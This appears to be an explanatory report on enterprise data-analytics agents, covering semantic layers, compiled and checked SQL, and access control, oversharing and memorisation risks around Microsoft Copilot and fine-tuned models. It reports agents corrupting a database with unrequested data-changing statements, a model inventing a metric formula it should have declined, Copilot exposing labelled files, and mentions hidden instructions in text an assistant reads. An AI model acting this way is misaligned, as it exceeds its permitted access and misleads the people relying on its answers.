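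Companies with capable agents still write many notes for them. At GitHub, the teams that own the data supply mandatory filters, business rules and definitions for the agent to read, according to *How we built an internal data analytics agent*. Such notes take a lot of work to maintain. The accuracy of Anthropic's agent fell from about 95% to about 65% in a month because the notes no longer matched the data. Anthropic's team now has engineers update the notes together with the code that builds the tables, and it deletes instructions that newer models no longer need. Stronger models can work with shorter notes on how to write a good query, but companies still have to update the notes that define terms such as revenue whenever the business changes.

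## The case for fixed business definitions and automatic checks

People who favour fixed definitions consider those notes the most important part of the system. The garage, for example, can write down once that service revenue means closed retail orders. It can then use ordinary software to enforce that rule on every query, whichever model writes it.

Supporters of this view disagree about how strictly to enforce business definitions. Some expect a capable model to follow a definition it has been given. Others want code to apply the definition, or at least to check the model's query against it.

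### What a semantic layer contains

According to Rumiantsau and Fokeev, a good semantic layer records:

- which table to use for which kind of question, such as online sales or sales through all channels
- the formula for each metric
- how the tables connect, and how products or regions roll up into larger groups
- quirks of the data, such as a promotion code of 1 that means "no discount"
- how to read vague phrases, such as whether "last quarter" counts back from today or from the latest date in the data

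Without a semantic layer, a senior analyst makes most of these decisions from memory, one question at a time.

The simplest form of the layer is a document that the model reads along with the question. The garage's document could be two sentences long: "Service revenue counts only closed retail orders. Each row of `order_lines` is one line of an order, so count order numbers, not rows." The model still writes the SQL and can ignore the document.

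The other form is code. The garage's definitions might look like this:

```yaml
metrics:
  service_revenue:
    description: Income from finished work that customers pay for
    expression: SUM(order_lines.amount)
    required_filters: [type = 'retail', status = 'closed']
  order_count:
    description: Number of orders, each counted once
    expression: COUNT(DISTINCT order_lines.order_id)
    required_filters: [type = 'retail', status = 'closed']
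  average_order:
    description: Service revenue per order
    expression: service_revenue / order_count
```

As in *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases*, each entry pairs a description for the model with an expression for the software. The model reads the manager's question and names the relevant entries, `service_revenue` and `average_order`. A compiler, a program that translates such a request into SQL, then inserts the formulas and filters. The resulting query returns 300 for both. If the manager asks for "customer lifetime value", the compiler finds no such entry and returns an error.

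The model still has to match the manager's words to an entry. Suppose the garage also defines `workshop_output`, which includes warranty work. If the model picks this entry by mistake, it gets error-free SQL for the wrong metric.

### A document for the model to read

Rumiantsau and Fokeev measured how a document alone affects models' answers to questions about a fictional retailer's data, which spans 25 tables. Three models answered 100 questions twice, once with only the schema and once with the schema and a document of about 9,000 characters. They had a single attempt each time and no tools. The results cover 99 questions because the reference query for one needed too much memory.

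With the document, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 67.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, from 46.5% to 68.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 45.5% to 68.7% for GPT-5.4. Much of the gain came from a few conventions in the document. Without it, for example, the models added up daily stock counts and reported totals about 1,000 times too high. They also counted "last quarter" back from today's date and found nothing, because the data ends in 2009.

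An exact McNemar test can check whether luck explains such a gain. It uses only the questions on which the two runs differ. Opus got 22 questions right only with the document and 5 right only without it. If the document made no difference, each of these 27 questions would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 22 to 5, in either direction, is

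$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{27}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{27} = \frac{2 \times 101{,}584}{134{,}217{,}728} \approx 0.0015$$

Luck is therefore a poor explanation. The other two models showed even larger gains.

The results call for caution, partly because both researchers work at Cube, which sells semantic layers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers, but it was also one of the three tested models and belongs to the same family as Opus 4.7. Any favouritism towards Claude should raise scores both with and without the document, so it would not easily create the gap. The document's author also knew the dataset, though not the final wording of the questions. Nearly a third of the answers were still wrong, often on questions about percentiles, correlations or other calculations that the document didn't define.

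Cube's *Why semantic layers make LLM analytics reliable* goes further, claiming that without a semantic layer a better model "will not recover the gap". The study cannot support that, because it compared three models of similar ability and 99 questions are too few to detect a five-point difference reliably. In Google's SynthCorp experiment, which covered a wider range of models, the strongest model beat the weakest by 21 points when given only the schema.

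The Cube study also does not show whether a company needs special tools to deliver the definitions. Ye (2026), in *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?*, separated the effect of the definitions from that of the tools using DABStep, a public test built on a payment company's records. The hard questions depend mostly on knowing that an empty field in the table of fee rules means the rule applies to every value. A model that reads the empty field as "unknown" calculates the wrong fee.

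Ye gave four models the same questions under four conditions. In the first, the model had only the schema. In the second, it also had tools for looking up definitions, but every definition was blank. In the third, its instructions included the payment company's manual, but it had no lookup tools. In the fourth, it had the tools with the definitions filled in. The table shows accuracy on the hard questions.

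| Model | Schema only (%) | Tools, blank definitions (%) | Manual in the instructions (%) | Tools with definitions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 13.9 | 19.3 | 22.9 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 22.6 | 22.6 | 42.9 | 56.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.9 | 38.0 | 23.8 | 68.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.0 | 51.2 | 50.3 | 77.4 |

The blank tools added at most 15 points, and filling in the definitions added another 26 to 36, so the written content matters most. Its form also matters, because the manual contained the same rules but helped much less. GPT-5.6 Sol included every fee condition the task needed in 98% of its queries when it could look up a single rule, but in only 4% when it had the whole manual in its instructions.

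Ye had to reconstruct the reference answers because the test's owners keep them secret. But when the owners graded GLM, it scored 51.9% with the definitions and 18.8% with the manual, a similar gap. The definitions covered fees, and on the few hard questions about other subjects they gave no detectable advantage over the manual.

### Code that writes the SQL

Ai (2026), in *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL*, built a system in which the model never writes SQL. It answers questions about an insurer's database as follows:

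1. The model quotes the phrases that matter in the question, such as "total premiums" and "agent".
2. Software matches these phrases to defined concepts and lists the approved routes between their tables.
3. The model chooses from that list. It cannot name a table, column or join.
4. Software reviews the choices and either writes the SQL or refuses. After a refusal, the model gets one fresh attempt.

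The compiler also guards against grain errors, because the definitions record which joins can multiply rows. For the garage, it would add up delivery charges in their own table before joining that table to the order lines, so order 1 would show a delivery charge of 10 instead of 20. If the compiler has no safe method for a calculation, it rejects the request.

Ai tested this system and the same model writing SQL directly on 38 questions, three times each. The compiled system was right all three times on 37 questions, compared with 21 for direct SQL. Over 114 runs each, direct SQL gave 29 wrong answers, while the compiled system gave none and refused once.

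These figures somewhat overstate the compiler's advantage. Ai developed it while looking at the test questions, and excluded six questions after seeing the results. With all 44 questions, the score is 38 against 22. As Ai acknowledges, the comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the definitions from that of the compiler, because the model that wrote SQL directly never saw the definitions.

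dbt Labs, which sells a semantic layer of the compiling kind, ran 11 questions from the same insurance test 20 times each. Ganz and Perigaud (2026), in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, report the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. The layer could express eight of the questions, and on those both models scored 100%, against 62.5% and 51.2% when they wrote SQL themselves. The other three questions needed more joins than the layer allows. On these it scored 0%, while direct SQL scored 70% and 100%.

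Ganz and Perigaud put more weight on how each method fails. When direct SQL fails, it returns a believable wrong number, while the layer returns an error message. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a refusal earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses one point. Over the 11 questions, the layer would score 8 and Sonnet's own SQL about 7.1 − 3.9 = 3.2. However, Ganz and Perigaud go too far in writing that the layer "never silently returns wrong data". In their preliminary runs, Claude Opus 4.6 answered only about 87% of the covered questions correctly with the layer, and a model that chooses the wrong metric will still get a number with no error message.

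A compiler also can't help with questions nobody anticipated. Ye turned the fee definitions into database views and got the right answer on all 176 tasks the views covered, but those were only 53% of the hard tasks. On the same 176 tasks, models that read the definitions and wrote their own SQL scored between 60.8% and 94.9%, so the views' lead shrank from 39 points with the weakest model to 5 with the strongest. Where stronger models are available, a company may get most of the benefit just by giving the model the written definitions, at least for questions like these.

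Ai and dbt Labs both recommend using the compiler for questions that the definitions cover and, if the company can tolerate some errors, letting the model write its own SQL for the rest. The manager needs to know which method produced a number, because only the compiler guarantees that the query uses the approved formula.

### Checks on SQL that the model has written

Pillai's GROUND takes a middle course, in which the model writes the SQL but software inspects it before it runs. Its main stages are:

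1. The system works out which metric, grouping and period the question concerns, and whether the question is ambiguous.
2. Software gathers the definitions, approved joins and required filters, along with the access rule for the person asking.
3. The system ties the user's terms to approved metrics and to the right grain.
4. The model writes a query or declines, giving a reason.
5. Software checks the query. If it finds a fault, it returns a list of faults and the model tries again, up to three times.
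6. The user receives the answer with the SQL, the definitions, the filters and any warnings.

The seven checks cover every kind of error in Pillai's list except unsupported explanations, which don't appear in SQL. The software checks that:

- every table and column exists
- the query contains the approved formula
- every join is on the approved list
- counts of orders use distinct order numbers
- every required filter is present
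- the user's access restriction is present and no wider than it should be
- the query has a date limit where the question needs one, and doesn't read whole tables unnecessarily

The garage query that returned 500 would fail the filter check because it lacks both conditions, and the grain check because it counts rows.

Pillai tested GROUND on 100 questions about invented car dealers. Of these, 82 needed a query, and the system should have declined or questioned the other 18. Three simpler systems used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8. The first received only the schema, the second received retrieved descriptions of tables and columns, and the third received the approved definitions but no access rule or checks.

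| System | Right answers (%) | Missing filters (%) | Access violations (%) | Any measured error (%) | Correctly declined (%) | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema only | 0 | 78 | 78 | 79 | 88.9 | 2,140 |
| Retrieved descriptions | 0 | 53 | 53 | 54 | 72.2 | 1,574 |
| Definitions only | 50.0 | 0 | 35 | 40 | 88.9 | 6,102 |
| GROUND | 95.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 94.4 | 10,714 |

GROUND used five times as many tokens as the schema-only system and took about 1.3 times as long. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and suppliers usually charge by the token. Most of the extra tokens are definitions that stay the same between questions, so storing the processed text for reuse should lower the bill.

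The two results of zero right answers are weak evidence about the model's skill. Service revenue in this test requires four filters that the schema doesn't mention, so a system without the definitions could hardly answer correctly.

Pillai also derived most of the reference answers from GROUND's own definitions, which could favour GROUND. A second test avoids this problem by using handwritten reference queries for 40 questions on real vehicle-safety complaints from the US road-safety agency. An access rule limited each manufacturer's analyst to that manufacturer's complaints. GROUND answered every question correctly without breaking the access rule, and averaged 97% correct in three later runs. The three simpler systems answered 62% to 68% of questions correctly and broke the access rule on 25% to 33%. The system with only the definitions broke it on 33%.

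A third set of 40 questions was meant to make GROUND fail. Sixteen of them asked for measures that sound reasonable but have no approved definition, such as "complaint severity index". Pillai ran these on four models. The "no definitions" columns average the two systems without definitions.

| Model | Right answers, no definitions (%) | Right answers, GROUND (%) | Invented metrics, no definitions (%) | Invented metrics, GROUND (%) |
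|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50 | 86 | 55 | 7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71 | 91 | 59 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61 | 60 | 48 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32 | 25 | 70 | 4 |

With GROUND, none of the four models left out a required filter or broke the access rule in any of three runs. Code controls both, so this result doesn't depend on the model. However, GPT-5.2 and Llama answered no more questions correctly than before. Fewer of their queries ran, which Pillai attributes in Llama's case partly to having to read so many rules. GROUND did better with these two models on the ordinary vehicle-safety questions, at 83% and 75%.

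The model still decides whether an approved metric fits the question and whether to ask for clarification. When asked for the year-on-year change in complaints, Opus 4.8 made up a formula in all three runs, although it should have declined. No check stopped it, because the software can compare a query with an approved formula only when one exists. At the garage, a filter check can guarantee that "service revenue" excludes warranty work, but it cannot determine whether revenue answers a manager's question about how busy the workshop was.

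### Knowing a rule and enforcing it

Pillai's central claim is that only enforcement keeps data from the wrong people. As evidence, Pillai reports that the system with exact definitions still broke the access rule on 35% of the dealer questions. But Pillai never gave that system the rule. It had the user's identity but would have had to infer that the manager for the West region may see only dealers in the West. GROUND both received the rule and checked for it, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of enforcing the rule from the effect of providing it.

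The retry counts suggest that knowing the access rule prevented most violations. Only 9 of GROUND's 82 queries needed revision for any of the seven reasons, so at most 9 first drafts can have broken the rule, compared with 35 questions for the system that hadn't been told it. The checks caught any violations that remained. A direct test would need a fifth system that receives the rule but has no checks.

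Ye's experiment supports the same conclusion for another kind of rule, a declared list of forbidden operations. Agents without declared rules submitted 166 statements that would have changed the data, and corrupted the database twice. Agents given the list never attempted a forbidden operation, so the software that would have blocked them was never triggered.

GROUND's perfect scores for filters and access are also partly a result of the scoring method. Pillai's evaluation software uses the same checks as GROUND, so any query that GROUND releases has already passed the test used to score it. Both would miss a violation that the checks cannot recognise. The hand-written answers in the vehicle-safety test offer some independent support. GROUND's numbers nearly always matched those answers, whereas a query that included other manufacturers' complaints would usually have returned a different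 number.

The violations also depend on how Pillai set up the database. The tests ran on SQLite, a simple database with no user accounts, so the database returned whatever the query asked for. A warehouse that applies row-level security would have blocked these leaks, whatever SQL the model wrote. The database is a better place to enforce access rules than a program that inspects SQL, because the rules then apply to every query from every tool, including queries that a pattern-matching check would misread. Pillai's result is still a useful warning for companies whose assistant connects through one shared account that can see everything.

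The case for enforcing business definitions is stronger, since a database has no built-in rule about what counts as revenue. *AgentOnto*, a conference paper by Pan, Zuo and colleagues (2027), compared two systems that had the same definitions. One wrote queries directly from the definitions, while the other drew up a plan, checked it against the definitions, and compiled it into a query. The test had 606 requests about development statistics and air quality, about a quarter of which called for a refusal or a question instead of a query.

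The system that wrote queries directly had the business definitions but still handled only 51.4% of requests correctly, and 50.9% of the results it returned were silent errors. With planning, checking and compiling, accuracy was 95.9% and the share of silent errors was 5.5%.

This seems to conflict with Ye's finding that the strongest model came within 5 points of the compiled version just by reading definitions. The results may differ because Ye's agents could look up one rule at a time and run trial queries, whereas the direct system in AgentOnto generated its query from the whole set of definitions. Pan and colleagues also built their reference answers with a model closely related to the one they tested, so a misreading shared by both could count as correct.

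### Agents that stop looking

A semantic layer can also do harm. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models as agents on 1,514 tasks involving files, databases, documents and the web. Each agent worked with and without a description of the data, which covered column meanings, sample values, units and connections between sources. The instructions required the agent to verify every entry.

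The description raised accuracy by 4.6 points for the two models that tended to give up early, and by 3.0 points for two that often answered without looking at the data. For the three strongest agents, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, accuracy fell by 0.4 points and the cost per task rose by 86%.

The description also changed the agents' behaviour in a way that the average does not show. In 73 runs, Opus did not use its tools when it had the description, although it had used them on the same tasks without it. The reverse happened in only 11 runs. Where the strongest agents stopped inspecting the data, their accuracy fell from 68% to 31%. In one group of tasks about water quality at beaches, the description was correct that each data sheet has one bacteria reading per row. Opus and Sonnet answered from the bacteria column alone. When they had no description, they had inspected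 the sheets and found other columns that the calculation also needed.

The descriptions were rarely wrong. Sourati and colleagues sampled 100 of the strongest agents' answers that had gone from right to wrong. The description had misled the agent in 2 cases, and the agent had stopped checking in 25.

These results suggest that more written context doesn't always help, but they don't refute the case for business definitions. A language model had written the descriptions from the data, so they contained little that a strong agent couldn't find there. The garage's rule about closed retail orders is different, because an agent can't infer it from four columns of data. Ye's definitions contained rules of that sort, and the strongest model gained 26 points from them. SynthCorp's glossary added less than 3 points because the agents could find the same definitions in other documents. A definition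 seems to help more when an agent would have more trouble finding it elsewhere.

The danger of skipped checks probably carries over to business definitions. Suppose the garage introduces a new status, "reopened", for jobs that come back within a week. An agent with no definition might notice the new value and ask about it, but one that has read "closed retail orders only" has less reason to look. A compiler will apply the old rule every time without checking for new values.

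### Who writes the definitions and keeps them current

Models can already write some of the definitions and data descriptions. Ganz and Perigaud had a model create three new tables, with their definitions, to cover the three questions that the dbt layer could not express. The layer could then express all 11 questions, and accuracy was 98.2% with Sonnet and 100% with GPT-5.3 Codex. The accuracy of direct SQL on the improved tables also rose, to 90.0% with Sonnet and 84.1% with GPT-5.3 Codex. Describing data seems to be even easier for models. On one of Sourati and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 gained 12.7 points from descriptions written by a very small model and 14.7 points from descriptions written by GPT-5.5.

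Some vendors conclude that companies needn't write definitions by hand. In *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt’s Semantic Layer Benchmark*, Muller-Molina (2026) describes software that examines the database automatically, and reports 220 correct answers out of 220 on dbt Labs' 11 published questions. Eleven questions are a small test, though, and automatic examination finds only what the data contains. It can discover that a column holds the values "retail" and "warranty", but someone in the finance department has to decide whether warranty work counts as revenue.

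Pan and colleagues' system was 87.5% accurate when it built its own definitions from a database, business documents and example tasks, compared with 95.9% in the experiment where the definitions were fixed beforehand. A company could reasonably let a model draft the definitions and have the people responsible for each metric correct them.

The amount of work depends on the form the definitions take. Ye points out that a company writes a document once per subject but must build and maintain ready-made views for each metric. A compiler like Ai's also needs a map from every concept to its tables, software for each type of calculation, and tests. Ai considers this worthwhile when definitions are stable and many queries share them, when questions involve complicated joins, and when a wrong answer has serious consequences. For a small database with simple questions, Ai thinks a document and direct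 SQL may be better.

All forms need upkeep, as Anthropic's outdated notes showed. Errors also emerge gradually. In an early version of GROUND, the model filtered on "Q4 2025" while the column stored "2025-Q4". The query passed every check but returned nothing. Pillai fixed this by adding a date rule to the definitions.

A correction can break answers that used to be right, so Pan and colleagues test each one before adopting it. They use one set of questions whose answers should change and another whose answers should stay the same, and the system keeps the old definitions if either set fails. In a trial with 22 corrections, this method fixed all the targeted errors and preserved all the earlier correct answers. Saving the corrections as text notes for the model fixed about 90% of the errors and preserved about 86% of the answers. In a manufacturer's live system, 20 of 24 test tasks succeeded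 at first, and all 24 succeeded after the team added a missing rule for calculating shares across price segments.

Refusals can guide this work. Each time a compiler rejects a request for "customer lifetime value", the company learns that someone wants a metric it hasn't defined. Pillai suggests passing such requests to the people who approve metrics.

A company may also have competing definitions in several tools. VentureBeat reports that Snowflake, Salesforce, dbt Labs and others have launched the Open Semantic Interchange to standardise how products record definitions. A shared format makes it easier to copy a definition from one product to another, but it doesn't settle disagreements. If the garage's sales team counts an order when the customer signs and its finance team counts it when the job closes, someone with authority over both teams has to choose a rule or give the two numbers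 different names. Until then, the software can only enforce whichever definition someone entered.

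## The case for limiting what the system can read

Many security teams put permissions before accuracy, because a correct revenue figure doesn't help if it reaches someone who shouldn't see it. The garage can correct a wrong figure next week, but it can't undo a leak of its salary list to the mechanics. A system without access to the list can't leak it, however the model behaves.

Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* that only strict access control can reliably prevent leaks. An access list always gives the same result, because a user is either on it or not. A filter that scans answers for sensitive text catches only some leaks, and training methods that reduce memorisation offer no firm guarantee. The researchers all work at Microsoft, which sells a product that uses their method.

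Outsiders can attack an assistant by hiding instructions in text that it reads, but company data also leaks without any attacker. An assistant may show employees files that someone left open to them by mistake. Employees paste confidential text into outside tools, whose providers may keep it or train on it. A model trained on a company's own records may repeat them.

### Files open to too many people

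Microsoft 365 Copilot can use only what the signed-in employee has permission to open, but employees can often open far more than anyone intended. Microsoft calls this oversharing and describes it as "one of the most common risks" for companies that deploy Copilot. Its guidance attributes oversharing to ordinary habits, such as saving an important file without checking who can read the folder, or sharing it with a large group instead of naming individuals. SharePoint, where Microsoft 365 keeps shared files, has a built-in group called "Everyone Except External Users" that covers the whole company.

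*A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026, *Fortune*) describes a comic sketch in which an employee asks Copilot to help write her first-quarter goals. Copilot finds a file named "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and suggests that she plan for her job ending in February. The sketch is fictional, but Michael Bargury of Zenity, a start-up that sells monitoring for AI agents, told John of "many cases" in which agents had revealed important information to employees who should not have had it. The article does not name the companies involved.

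In the sketch, Brenda could have opened that file at any time if she had known about it. An employee who spent ten seconds on each of 20,000 readable files would need about 56 hours, and a keyword search helps only someone who guesses the right word. An assistant that searches by meaning can connect a question about next quarter's goals with a restructuring plan, so Brenda finds the file without looking for it. Bargury argues that companies' permission systems relied on the difficulty of finding files to deter curious employees. Redmond (2026) writes in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026* that when Copilot launched, permissions were "an unmanaged jungle" and companies relied on obscurity for security. Over 30 million people now have paid Copilot licences.

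*Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports on a survey of 327 IT and security managers at British and American organisations, run by Syskit, which sells software for governing Microsoft 365. In 41% of the organisations, some SharePoint sites were open to all staff, and 33% had files shared with "Everyone". In the previous two years, 39% had confirmed a security incident linked to wrong settings or excessive access. Syskit did not ask whether an AI assistant was involved in these incidents, so the loose permissions are better documented than the harm AI has done through them.

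Checking the permissions of the person who asks isn't always enough. Suppose Alice in human resources has an assistant draft a reply to Bob, and the draft draws on a pay policy that only her department may read. Alice may read the policy, but Bob, who may not, receives part of it in the reply. Bhatt and colleagues would therefore limit the assistant to material that everyone in the exchange may read.

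Shared agents can cause a similar leak. In Syskit's survey, 9% of organisations had let an agent inherit the full permissions of whoever deployed it. If a director sets up such an agent for the sales team, the team may be able to query the director's files.

### Text that leaves the company

In 2023, engineers at Samsung put internal source code into ChatGPT. In May of that year, Bloomberg reported that Samsung had banned generative AI tools on company devices, partly because it could not easily retrieve or delete text held on outside servers.

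This behaviour is now common, although one widely quoted figure exaggerates it. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), a press release about its annual study of data breaches, puts employees' use of "shadow AI", or unapproved AI tools, at 45%. According to National Law Review's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026), which quotes the study itself, that figure covers all regular users of AI on company devices, "authorized or not". The study's more relevant figure is that 67% of users access AI services on those devices through non-company accounts. They submit source code most often.

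Surveys by security vendors offer similar evidence. In Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026*, 52% of employees admitted to using AI tools without approval, and 39% of those, or about one in five employees overall, had shared confidential company documents with them. In a survey reported by the Journal of Accountancy, 57% of employees who used unapproved tools said their direct managers knew and supported it.

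The damage is harder to measure. IBM's 2026 study of data breaches found that the share of security incidents involving shadow AI more than doubled in a year, to 43%, according to Cybersecurity Dive. But all 602 organisations in the study had suffered a breach, and an incident can involve an unapproved tool that didn't cause it.

What happens to pasted text depends on the account. Consumer versions of chatbots commonly store conversations, and their providers may train models on them unless the user opts out. Business contracts usually rule out training. The same product can therefore be safe or unsafe for company data. In a survey of 2,000 people by BlackFog (2026), another security vendor, 34% admitted to using free versions of company-approved tools.

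Providers can also end up keeping text they had promised to delete. In 2025 an American court hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted. The order stood for several months and did not cover the enterprise version.

Samsung also feared that its code might reach other users. There is no public evidence that it did, but the fear has some basis. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that used prompts alone to extract word-for-word training data, including contact details, from a commercial chatbot.

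Even an approved assistant can send text outside the company. Bertram (2026) explains in *Stop Copilot Web Searches from Leaking Sensitive Data* that when Copilot needs current information, it turns the prompt into a query for an external search service. If an employee asks whether to buy a competitor, the query could include that competitor's name.

### Models trained on company records

Some companies fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on a smaller collection of their own records. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a model fine-tuned on human-resources data and then opened to all staff. An employee who can't open the pay policies can still ask the model about them. File permissions don't prevent this because the model answers from its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, rather than from the files. It can leak a policy by paraphrasing it, even if it hasn't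 memorised any of the wording.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured when such models memorise details of individual records. They split a set of records at random into halves and trained one model on each. For each token x in a record from the first half, they compared the probability p that the first model gave it with the probability p_ref from the second model, which had never seen the record:

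$$\text{advantage} = \log p(x) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

Suppose the records are personnel files, and Anna's salary is a single token. If the first model gives the correct salary a probability of 0.5 and the second gives it 0.001, the advantage is log 500, or about 6.2. Both models will give "Yours sincerely" a high probability at the end of a letter, so the advantage for those words is close to zero. The measure therefore separates what a model has stored about Anna from what it has learned about letters in general.

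In one test, the researchers trained the model to copy an applicant's email address, phone number and home address out of an invented job application, which requires no memory. They then removed the application and gave the model only the applicant's name and application number, so it could fill in the details only if it had memorised them.

Memorisation was worse with small sets of records and high learning rates. It also kept growing after further training stopped improving results on new records. Stopping at that point removed much of the memorisation but helped least with rare details that can't be predicted from the rest of the record, such as most phone numbers and salaries.

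Keeping personal details out of the text a model learns to write may not stop it from memorising them. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) found in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* that models also memorise personal data that appears only in their training inputs. A model trained only to sort support tickets into categories might therefore retain a customer's phone number.

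Technical remedies can reduce memorisation, but they have drawbacks. Differential privacy is a training method that mathematically limits how much any single record can affect the model. In Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' tests, it removed most of the benefit of fine-tuning. Their own method instead penalises the model whenever its advantage on a token passes a set threshold. This brought memorisation close to the level of a model not trained on the records, with little loss of usefulness. But it does not provide the guarantee that Bhatt and colleagues demand about who can learn what.

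They would let people use a fine-tuned model only if they may read every document in its training set:

$$\text{permitted users} = \bigcap_{d \,\in\, \text{training documents}} \text{readers}(d)$$

If Alice, Bob and Charlie may all read the Leeds lease, but only Alice and Charlie may read the pay policy, Bob can't be allowed to use a model trained on both. To give Bob access, the company has to leave the pay policy out of the training data. Across a whole company, very few people may have access to every document, so the company has to choose between a model trained on more documents for a few people and one trained on fewer documents for many. Microsoft's Copilot Tuning, which fine-tunes models on customers' data, looks for a good compromise by treating each existing access list as a possible group of users.

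Much of the evidence on memorisation comes from small models and invented or public records. It shows that fine-tuned models can repeat their training data, but not how often this has happened at companies. A company can also avoid the problem by using retrieval instead of fine-tuning. The software can then check permissions each time someone asks a question, so an employee loses access as soon as their name is removed from the access list.

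### Cleaning up permissions

The most direct remedy for oversharing is to correct the permissions. Microsoft advises administrators to hide the "Everyone Except External Users" group from the sharing menu, limit links to named people by default, close or delete inactive sites, and run reports to find widely shared files. They can then restrict a sensitive site to a chosen group, which also removes it from everyone else's Copilot answers.

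In Syskit's survey, only 43% of organisations had thoroughly reviewed permissions before deploying AI tools. Part of the reason is that reviews take a lot of work. EPC Group, a consultancy, notes that one of Microsoft's reports lets administrators request reviews of up to 1,000 sites a month. A company with 12,000 sites would need a year to request reviews of them all, unless it wrote its own scripts. Many sites also have no owner who could say who needs access, a concern for 47% of the organisations surveyed. Although 83% said they knew exactly who could access sensitive data, only 4% could produce a full access report within an hour.

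Administrators can contain the problem faster by hiding whole sites from Copilot instead of changing permissions. However, the change may not take effect for more than a week on sites with over 500,000 items, according to EPC Group.

### Labels and data loss prevention

A sensitivity label is a tag such as "Confidential" on a file or email. Data loss prevention (DLP) software stops labelled or sensitive content from being processed or sent out. A company can write a DLP rule that bars Copilot from using anything labelled "Confidential", even when the employee who asks is allowed to read it.

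Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, warns that Copilot can still read a file labeled "Highly Confidential" unless the label itself restricts use of the file or a DLP rule for Copilot covers it. Even with a rule in place, citations and file titles can still appear. Brenda could have learned most of what she needed to know from the title alone.

Rules based on labels also miss files that nobody has labelled. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans to let DLP keep such files out of answers from Cowork, one of its AI tools, if software has already classified them as sensitive. Microsoft expects to release this in January 2027. Since early 2026, DLP for Copilot has also covered sensitive data that employees type into prompts, according to a notice from Microsoft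 (2025).

DLP rules can fail. On 21 January 2026, customers began to report that Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled confidential despite DLP rules against it. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that Microsoft acknowledged the problem in an advisory dated 3 February and was rolling out a fix by 10 February. A coding error had let Copilot read labelled emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. The article also describes a test of the repaired rule with a confidential email about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot correctly refused to disclose the content but said it had found an internal reference, which confirmed that something called Project Bunny existed.

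In a statement published in Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*, Microsoft said the error gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see. That is plausible because users had written the emails themselves. Microsoft did not disclose how many customers the error affected.

Security teams can cite this incident in favour of putting permissions first, because the permissions still worked when the DLP rule failed. But it also weakens the sharp distinction that Bhatt and colleagues draw between strict checks and unreliable ones. The rule only had to check whether an email had a confidential label, so it should have given the same result every time. Strict checks, including access lists, are only as reliable as the code that applies them.

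### Contracts and private hosting

A contract can forbid the provider from keeping prompts or training on them. But it covers only the company's own accounts, and two-thirds of the AI users in Verizon's study used other accounts.

A company can instead run a model on its own machines, so that no provider receives the prompts, but it then has to secure those machines itself. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports from IBM's study that 30% of breaches involved data on companies' own premises, more than in any other location, although these breaches cost the least on average. This doesn't prove that private hosting is riskier, since companies may keep more of their data there. In the same study, over 20% of organisations reported a breach aimed at AI models or applications. According to IBM (2026), the most common causes were in the surrounding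 systems, such as plug-ins and badly configured cloud services, and a private model needs surrounding systems too.

Neither measure addresses oversharing. A privately hosted assistant with a perfect contract would still show Brenda the restructuring plan.

### What restrictions cost

Fear of oversharing has slowed the use of assistants. Palmer (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*, reports on a July survey by CoreView, a vendor of security software for Microsoft 365, in which two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot. Of these, 73%, or about half of all the organisations surveyed, gave the surfacing of confidential information as a reason. CoreView profits from this concern, and Palmer's article doesn't give the sample size. In Syskit's survey, 76% of organisations had deployed or piloted an AI tool on their Microsoft 365 data, so if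 its figures are right, many of the delays must have been temporary or partial.

Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* recommends hiding the most sensitive areas from Copilot first, without waiting until every permission is correct, and then looking for less obvious oversharing. This seems sensible, since a company can usually identify its payroll and legal sites in an afternoon.

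Hiding too much makes the assistant less useful. One Microsoft setting limits company-wide search to a list of up to 100 approved sites. Syskit's *Oversharing and Microsoft 365 Copilot* points out that employees may then be unable to find their own project files. Withholding documents can also greatly reduce accuracy, as it did in the SynthCorp results for models given only the schema.

Restrictions can also cause silent errors. If the assistant can't read the email that changed the Leeds notice period, it will report the old one. *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages* (Redmond, 2026) shows that when a DLP rule blocks an email, Copilot tells the user that company policy kept some relevant content out of the answer. But an employee without permission to open the email can't expect such a warning, because it would reveal that the email exists.

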